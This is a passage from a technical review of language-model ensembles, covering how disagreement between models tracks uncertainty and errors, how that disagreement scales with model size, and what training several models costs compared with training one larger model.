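The two models make the same predictions in both rows, so they disagree by the same amount. If the true probability is 60%, their errors cancel and the spread accounts for almost all of the error. If it is 90%, both predictions are far too low and the spread accounts for only 9% of the error. We can't tell from the predictions alone which case applies.

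Small ensembles show less spread than large ones. With two members, the spread is about half that of a very large ensemble, and with three it is about two thirds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply the spread of S members by S / (S − 1). The figures below include this correction unless stated otherwise.

### Why more members don't help with shared errors

As with reward models, adding members to an ensemble cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. If no model of a given size and design can represent some pattern in text, training more of them with new seeds will not help.

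*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) notes that all members of an ensemble usually come from the same class of models, so their disagreement doesn't include the error of the class itself. *DEUP* (2021) warns that omitting this error can slow active learning, because the procedure doesn't request the labels that would correct a mistake the members share.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman demonstrated the problem by using an ensemble of small networks to learn a curve from noisy points. On the left side of the graph, the curve oscillated quickly and the points had almost no noise. Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, made all the networks miss the same oscillations, so they disagreed little there and greatly overestimated the noise.

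*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It proves that, with enough data, retraining a model many times on randomly reweighted examples gives a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In its experiments, most of the estimated uncertainty came from varying the random seed, which ordinary ensembles also do. But the proof assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities exactly. This rules out error from limited capacity, so the result doesn't conflict with the others.

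Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the invisible part mainly to limited capacity. Their measurements can't separate this cause from gaps in the training text or flaws in the training method, which would also affect every member.

### Spread shrinks as models grow, but other errors shrink faster

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 ensembles of public models on web text from August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. In 28 ensembles, drawn from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, the members differed only in their seed. Another 27 combined reruns or slightly different training recipes, and 17 involved larger differences, such as pairing a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size. The researchers also trained their own character-level models, which predict text one byte at a time and have between 0.86 and 170 million parameters. These added 35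 combinations of model size and amount of training data.

In each family, the spread fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

spread = c × N^(−γ)

The constant c differs between families, and the exponent γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part also followed a power law, with a larger exponent. C4 and Dolma, in the table, are the text collections the DataDecide models were trained on.

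| Models | Exponent for spread | Exponent for the invisible part | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

For the DataDecide models trained on C4, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the spread by 10^(−0.162), or 0.69, and the invisible part by 10^(−0.240), or 0.58. The next table starts from the largest of these models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured and applies the two factors twice. Losses are in nats per byte of text, and their estimated floor is 0.317.

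| Parameters | Spread | Invisible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion (measured) | 0.0208 | 0.1717 | 10.8% |
| 12.8 billion (extrapolated) | 0.0143 | 0.0988 | 12.7% |
| 128 billion (extrapolated) | 0.0099 | 0.0569 | 14.8% |

The share of avoidable loss that appears as disagreement between seeds grows by about two percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasise this growth, which also implies that an ensemble becomes more competitive with one larger model of equal total budget. But the share remains low. Even at 128 billion parameters, about 85% of the avoidable loss would not appear as disagreement.

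Once the character-level models had seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter, training on more data changed their spread surprisingly little. This makes it hard to interpret disagreement as the uncertainty that more data would remove. It may be closer to a measure of randomness in the training procedure.

The remaining disagreement is concentrated on difficult tokens. In the Pythia models, spread fell more slowly with size for tokens where a separate model's prediction had high entropy. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia models trained with different seeds. By the end of training, these models gave similar predictions for common words such as "the" but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training, when each gave every token a nearly equal probability.

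Spread was also higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes in musical notation and formal mathematical proofs. In some cases it was several times as high as on ordinary web text. This suggests that disagreement could help recognise unusual inputs.

### How the result depends on the floor

Nobody knows the true floor for ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by fitting curves to the models' losses, which gave 0.317 nats per byte and a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss they measured, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The ranges in the table of exponents show how the projections change as the floor varies between these limits.

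The choice of floor doesn't affect the spread, but it can change whether the visible share grows or shrinks with model size. From 76 million to 1.28 billion parameters, the spread of the C4 models fell by 38% and their total loss by 26%. If the floor were zero, the visible share would have fallen from 4.9% to 4.1%. With a floor of 0.317, the avoidable loss fell by 48%, so the visible share rose from 9.1% to 10.8%.

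For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between 0.144 and 0.204, all below the plausible range. The visible share therefore probably grew over the model sizes measured, but how large it is remains uncertain.

Extrapolating to larger models is also uncertain. The data fit about equally well whether a power law describes the invisible part of the avoidable loss or all of it. In the second case, the avoidable loss shrinks faster than the spread, so the visible share would eventually exceed 100%. That is impossible, so at least one of the laws would have to break down at some size. The current models are too small to show which description is right.

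### Whether disagreement shows where the errors are

A small visible share on average could still be useful if disagreement is highest where the errors are largest. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a larger model's predictions as the truth and measured how far the ensemble members' predictions were from them at each token. They tried to predict this error from the spread of the members' predictions, from the entropy of one member's predictions, and from a linear probe on that member's activations.

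The table gives R² for the largest models tested in each family. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average error, and negative for anything worse.

| Ensemble | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |

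Spread was the best predictor in every row. In Gleave and Irving's shared-base ensemble, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error, though they used a different task and measure. These results are some of the best evidence that separate pre-training gives useful uncertainty estimates for individual predictions.

The comparison with probes is less convincing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted each probe on only 1,152 tokens from the public models, although the activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers per token. Ahdritz and colleagues' probes could separate missing knowledge from open-ended text very well, so the negative scores are more likely due to too few examples than to a lack of information in the activations.

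Spread also did worse than entropy in the character-level models at every size. The Qwen result may be too high because the larger model used as the truth was Qwen2.5-72B, so both the spread and the measured error increase wherever Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5. In every family, the test also misses errors that the ensemble shares with the larger model.

### Does uncertainty collapse in large models?

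Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, warned that epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow, meaning that the members of an ensemble stop disagreeing. The argument begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers in different ways, from 24 single models to two groups of 12. The larger the groups, the less their averaged predictions differed, because averaging within each group cancelled most of the individual differences. Disagreement between the groups also became somewhat less reliable for identifying images from an unfamiliar dataset.

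Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles an ensemble of smaller networks. It adds up contributions from many internal units, so their differences may cancel before they reach the output. In a test on handwritten digits, the members of an ensemble disagreed less when the networks were wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different sets of weights. These smaller networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. Kirsch acknowledges that this result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

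The language model results suggest that any such effect is weak. In the character-level models, the number of parameters grows with the cube of the width. If doubling the width were like averaging twice as many independent parts, the spread would halve. The fitted laws imply that the spread falls by only about 16% to 22%, depending on the text.

Kirsch agrees with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that disagreement shrinks as models grow. Whether this is a problem depends on how the number of errors changes. In the digit experiment, wider networks made about as many mistakes, but their disagreement revealed less about them. In language models, errors fall faster than disagreement, so an ensemble reveals slightly more of the errors that remain. A system that sends outputs for human review when disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold would still send fewer with larger models, so developers would have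 to reset the threshold for each model size.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) also found power laws, mostly in image classifiers. Uncertainty usually fell as training data grew, unlike in the character-level language models. The effect of model size depended on the method and the type of network. With dropout, uncertainty fell slowly as vision transformers grew, with exponents below 0.2. In ResNets, an older kind of image network, uncertainty stayed roughly flat with dropout and rose with IVON, the variational optimiser.

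They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, with low-rank adapters. The estimated uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used, probably because the model had already learned from so much text in pre-training. An estimate that covers only the adapters may therefore be a poor measure of what the model still has to learn.

Rosso and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty usually isn't negligible even with very large datasets, and the slow decline in spread supports this. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the laws describing this decline cover only the visible part of the uncertainty, so we can't tell from them whether the estimates track the models' actual errors.

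### Sharing the first part of training

Developers could save money by training one model part of the way, copying it, and continuing to train each copy on the remaining text in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this late branching on character-level models with up to 170 million parameters. They made the copies after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% or 62.5% of training and compared the resulting spread with that of completely separate runs. The results roughly followed this law:

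share of spread lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

If k members share a fraction f of their training, training them all takes as much compute as f + k × (1 − f) single runs. The table applies both formulas to an ensemble of five.

| Shared fraction of training | Cost in single runs | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 31% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 82% |

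Having five models share the first tenth of training saves only 8% of the compute but loses almost a third of the spread. Sharing half takes as much compute as training three separate models, which would be a better use of it. Without the correction for ensemble size, three separate models show 67% of the spread of a very large ensemble of separate models, while five that share half their training show only about 30%. Late branching makes most sense for developers who can't afford even a second full run.

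The 90% figure is an extrapolation, since no copies in the experiment shared more than 62.5% of their training. The law must also fail near the end of training, because it predicts an 86% loss of spread when models share all their training, whereas such models are identical and have no spread. The true loss at 90% may therefore be higher than 82%.

Larger models may keep more of their disagreement when they share part of their training. After sharing 62.5% of training, two models with 2.7 million parameters each kept 25% of their disagreement, while two with 170 million each kept 38%. This trend is tentative because each figure comes from a single pair of models.

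Copies made after 0.5% of training kept at least 90% of the spread, even though they started from the same weights. Separate runs that differed only in their starting weights had, on average, 4% less spread than runs that also differed in data order. Either source of randomness is therefore almost enough by itself to produce the full spread, provided the models diverge early. Copies made later also ended up with much more similar weights.

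This supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture that copies of one pre-trained model stay too similar, at least in how they predict the next token. The law may be too pessimistic for reward models, which learn a new task during fine-tuning and can learn different things from the new labels. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles that shared a pre-trained base achieved roughly 40% to 70% of the improvement that separately pre-trained ensembles did.

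### Adapters and penalties for agreement

Low-rank adapters need fewer computing resources than full copies, but they reduce the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze models after 62.5% of training and trained two adapters on the remaining text. The adapter pairs had a quarter to half the spread of full copies trained from the same point, or about 9% to 18% of the spread of separate runs.

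Larger adapters improved the individual models' predictions but did not reliably increase the spread. Even the largest adapters had less than half the spread of full copies. Pooling the predictions of two adapters also gave a worse prediction than continuing to train one model. The researchers used a different optimiser for the adapters and did not retune the learning rate for each model size, so the training setup may explain some of the difference.

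Training can also reward copies for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added this reward to the training loss of one copy in each pair and trained the other as usual. At full strength, the reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7 in models with 2.8 to 51 million parameters. But the increase in the copies' average loss was 93% to 106% of the increase in spread, so the pooled predictions hardly improved and sometimes got worse. The best setting they tried, half strength in the smallest model, closed only about 4% of the gap in pooled loss between late copies and separate runs.

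Most of the added disagreement therefore came from making one member worse. The test measured only average loss, so it does not show whether forced disagreement could help identify individual errors. Some ensembles of reward models use similar training terms for that purpose.

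## What several models cost and when they are worth it

Sharing part of the training costs less but removes much of the disagreement between models, so developers who want to keep all of that disagreement have to pay for separate pre-training runs. Whether separate runs are worth the money depends on how large the models are, how often all of them have to run, and what else the same budget could buy.

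### Training costs and running costs

The computation needed to pre-train a language model is roughly

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and training five such models takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴.

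The research group Epoch AI converts operations into dollars by calculating the hours of chip time required and multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. It assumes that a chip's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour, training one of these models costs about $0.8 million and training five costs about $4.1 million.

The most expensive known training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to estimates of hardware and energy costs in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. At $500 million a run, five runs would cost $2.5 billion. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of leading runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise fivefold in a little under two years, so training five copies of today's leading model would use roughly the budget for a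 model two years ahead.

Doing five final runs instead of one would raise a developer's research budget less than fivefold, because most of the computation goes into experiments that come before the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Repeating each of those runs four more times would have added about $2 billion, or 40%. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

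The extra computation for running several models is harder to avoid. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter when running a model and about six when training it, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has taken as much computation as training it did. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, including users' prompts. If all five models process every prompt and answer, each answer also takes five times as much computation.

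Some uses don't need all five models for every answer. Suppose a developer wants to choose which of a million 1,000-token examples people should label. Scoring them all with five 70-billion-parameter models takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02% of what it took to train the models. Almost all the computation for an ensemble used in active learning therefore goes into training it. A system that decides whether to abstain from each answer also needs extra computation every time, unless it runs the other models only in some cases.

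### The same budget spent on one larger model

Comparing five models with one of the same size is unfair, because the five use five times the computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe two fairer comparisons for an ensemble of S models. The single model can have S times as many parameters and train on the same data, or it can have √S times as many parameters and train on √S times as much data. Both options match the ensemble's training computation:

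| Option | Parameters | Training tokens per model | Training operations | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Five models | 5 × 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10¹¹ |
| One larger model, same data | 350 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10¹¹ |
| One larger model, more data | 157 billion | 3.1 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |

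The model with more data is the stronger alternative to the ensemble when fresh text is available. It keeps the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, and it takes less than half as much computation to run as the ensemble.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argued from experiments with image classifiers that a larger single network can provide everything an ensemble does. In one test, they compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had almost the same error on both familiar and unfamiliar images. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles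 of equal quality. Ensembling and enlarging a network therefore corrected largely the same mistakes.

In the same study, disagreement between ensemble members gave little extra warning that an image was unfamiliar. Members did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain by itself. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same whether the images were familiar or not. Ensembles that combined different architectures were also no more accurate on unfamiliar images than their accuracy on familiar ones predicted.

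This is a serious challenge to ensembles, but Abe and colleagues matched the single network to the ensemble by performance, so the result doesn't show which needs less compute. They also acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to find. The result may not hold for text either. In most of the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, disagreement between models predicted errors on individual tokens better than one model's entropy did.

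### When an ensemble would overtake a larger model

Since the spread is what an ensemble gains from pooling, the ensemble beats a larger model when

spread > members' average loss − larger model's loss

Both sides shrink as models grow, and the winner at large sizes depends on which side shrinks faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that the ensemble eventually wins if four assumptions hold:

- The avoidable loss is the sum of one term that falls with model size and another that falls with the amount of data, both with the same exponent.
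- Spread falls with model size by a smaller exponent, and the amount of data doesn't affect it.
- The members have the best ratio of data to parameters for their budget, and so does the larger model when it gets more data.
- These laws continue to hold at sizes far beyond those measured.

At 1.28 billion parameters, the DataDecide models trained on C4 had an avoidable loss of about 0.193 nats per byte. Pooling two of them should reduce this by about 0.010, or 5%. In this family, training data grows with model size, and avoidable loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.253. One model with √2 times the parameters and data should therefore reduce the loss by more, about 0.016, or 8%.

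The pair's gain shrinks more slowly as model size increases, with an exponent of 0.162. The two gains become equal when the models are about 130 times as large, at around 170 billion parameters each. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put this threshold between 20 and 750 billion, depending on the assumed minimum loss. For Pythia pairs compared with one larger model trained on the same data, their range is 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member. Both ranges are very rough because they leave out other sources of error.

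Even if pairs of models become competitive at sizes that developers already train, ensembles of five may not. At 1.28 billion parameters, pooling five DataDecide models should recover about 9% of the avoidable loss, compared with about 18% for one larger model with the same total budget. By the same calculation, the ensemble would overtake the larger model only at roughly 5 trillion parameters per member.

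Most of the ensembles measured still had a higher loss than the larger model, though the gap generally narrowed with size. The table gives examples, with losses in nats per byte. The character-level models and the DataDecide models were scored on different text, so losses are comparable only within a row.

| Ensemble | Pooled loss | Single model | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 character-level models, 6.5 million parameters each | 0.918 | 21 million, same data | 0.859 |
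| 3 character-level models, 51 million each | 0.795 | 170 million, same data | 0.764 |
| 2 DataDecide models, 371 million each | 0.559 | 759 million, same data | 0.565 |
| 2 DataDecide models, 371 million each | 0.559 | 598 million, 24% more data | 0.559 |

The single character-level models have 11% to 12% more total parameters, a difference too small to explain the gaps. The DataDecide pair, one of the exceptions that did well, beat the model trained on the same data but only tied with the one trained on more data. None of these DataDecide models had finished its training schedule, so the result might differ for models tuned to each budget.

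Ensembles did better on specialised text such as chess games and formal proofs, where spread is higher and many ensembles beat a single model with the same budget. Using several models may therefore be more worthwhile for a system that often handles unusual inputs.

### When text is scarce

Developers with more computation usually train larger models on more new text. That may change, because the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by only about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how developers should train if text were limited and computation were not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. Their standard model had 300 million parameters, so there was less than one token per parameter instead of the usual 20.

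With ordinary training, models that had too many parameters or made too many passes over the text fitted it too closely and did worse on new text. Increasing weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, to up to 30 times the usual amount solved this problem. Larger models then always did better, and their loss closely followed a curve that flattens out at 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size.

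They then trained several 300-million-parameter models with different seeds and pooled their predictions. The loss again followed a curve, but with a lower limit:

| Training method with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best result from ordinary training | 3.75 |
| Limit for one ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Limit for ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
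| Limit for ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

Three models were enough to beat the single-model limit. Both limits are extrapolations, but the single-model limit varied by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with other seeds, much less than the 0.09 gap between the two limits (3.43 and 3.34).

Training several models is more worthwhile when text is scarce, because the stronger alternative, a larger model trained on more data, isn't available. Extra parameters can't supply facts that the text doesn't contain, and a single model trained on a small sample learns accidental patterns. Separate models learn partly different accidental patterns, and pooling their predictions cancels the ones that differ. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that when any of several features would be enough to classify an example, a single network tends to learn only one, and different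 networks happen to learn different ones.

The best ensemble settings fit this explanation. They used about twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay, so each member fitted its training text more closely than was best for a single model. But very small members were not good enough, as the limit for ensembles of 150-million-parameter models was worse than 3.43.

The advantage persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most that Kim and colleagues tried. Leading models train on trillions, so general pre-training may still be far from running short of text. A shortage is more likely in specialised fields. Kim and colleagues tested such a case by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with the original settings, 35.8% with better settings and 40.6% with an ensemble of eight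 models. A single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%.

All eight models in that ensemble started from the same Llama model, so combining copies of one base model can improve accuracy when there is little text for further training. The experiment didn't test whether disagreement among the models revealed errors.

### Compressing an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble. It can remove most of an ensemble's running costs. Kim and colleagues did this in three steps:

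1. They trained eight models with 300 million parameters each on the 200 million tokens.
2. They let the ensemble write new text without a prompt.
3. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original text.

The best ordinary model of this size had a loss of 3.57 and the ensemble had 3.32. The student reached 3.36, which preserved 83% of the improvement while using an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run. Training took more compute than for the ensemble alone, because after training all eight models the developer also has to generate the text and train the student.

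The student also beat 3.43, the estimated limit for single models of any size, so that limit applies to a particular way of training on scarce text and not to what a single model can represent. A student trained on text from just one 300-million-parameter model got roughly two thirds of the improvement that the ensemble's student did, reaching about 3.43.

A student trained this way loses information about how much the ensemble's members disagree. Suppose half the members give "rabbit" a 90% chance and half give it 10%. Text sampled from the ensemble will contain "rabbit" about half the time, so the student learns to predict 50%. It learns the same prediction if every member gives "rabbit" a 50% chance. The student can therefore still help with abstaining, but not with active learning.

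To keep the members' disagreement, the student has to learn more than their average prediction. It could have a separate output for each member, or predict how much the members disagree alongside its answer. Another option is to train several small students, as Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) do in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*. Their students are draft models, which some systems already use to speed up a large model. A draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

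Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty has two parts:

estimated uncertainty = disagreement among the drafts + distance of the drafts' average from the large model

The sum equals the drafts' average distance from the large model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but treating it as the large model's epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the drafts differ from one another as plausible versions of the large model would. To encourage such differences, Park and colleagues trained six 3-billion-parameter drafts on separate portions of text written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

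On school mathematics problems, this training reduced the error in the estimated size of the uncertainty by 38% compared with untrained drafts, which were small Llama models used without further training. The ranking improved less, with the correlation rising from 0.88 to 0.92. The training did not improve the detection of wrong answers, where the AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts and 0.785 with untrained ones.

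The method's target was also a simulated ensemble, which Park and colleagues made by adding random noise to the weights of a single 8-billion-parameter model. It therefore contained no disagreement between separate pre-training runs, and it is still unknown whether small student models can preserve that kind of disagreement.

The savings depend on the size of the draft models. Running the large model once and six 3-billion-parameter drafts takes slightly more computation than the comparison method, which runs the large model three times. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the AUROC is 0.778 and the computation falls to 58% of that method's, which is still 75% more than running the large model once. A system that uses drafts only for speed needs just one draft model.

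### Lower loss and better error detection

Most of these comparisons measure prediction quality, so they don't show which option detects errors best. Suppose a larger model gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong and an ensemble with the same budget gets 100 wrong. A person then checks the 150 answers that each system marks as most doubtful. If these include 40 of the larger model's errors and 70 of the ensemble's, 40 errors remain for the larger model and 30 for the ensemble, which makes the ensemble the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

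Conversely, an ensemble can have a lower loss while its disagreement adds little information beyond a single model's probabilities. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models came close to this, since penalising disagreement hardly helped.

Neither Ravanbakhsh and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested error detection with equal computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement predicted errors better than entropy did, but they took the entropy from one member of the ensemble, so disagreement used two or three times as much computation. A fair test would give the single model the same total computation as the ensemble and compare how well each identifies its own errors. Abe and colleagues came closest to this test. They matched image classifiers by performance and found no advantage for ensembles.

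The value of detecting errors also depends on the use. The 100,000 comparisons in Gleave and Irving's example would take about 8,300 hours, or about $250,000 at $30 an hour. Halving the number of labels would save $125,000, but training four additional 70-billion-parameter models would cost about $3.3 million under the earlier assumptions. The savings could justify the extra models only if the same ensemble served many projects or the labels were much more expensive, for instance because they required experts. An epinet or a set of small heads adds so little computation that it could pay for itself in a single project.

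Separate pre-training is more promising for reward models, because they can be much smaller than the model they help train. Pre-training five 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each takes less than 1% of the computation needed for one 70-billion-parameter model. The developer would still have to compare them with one larger reward model, which did as well as five smaller ones in Eisenstein and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries.
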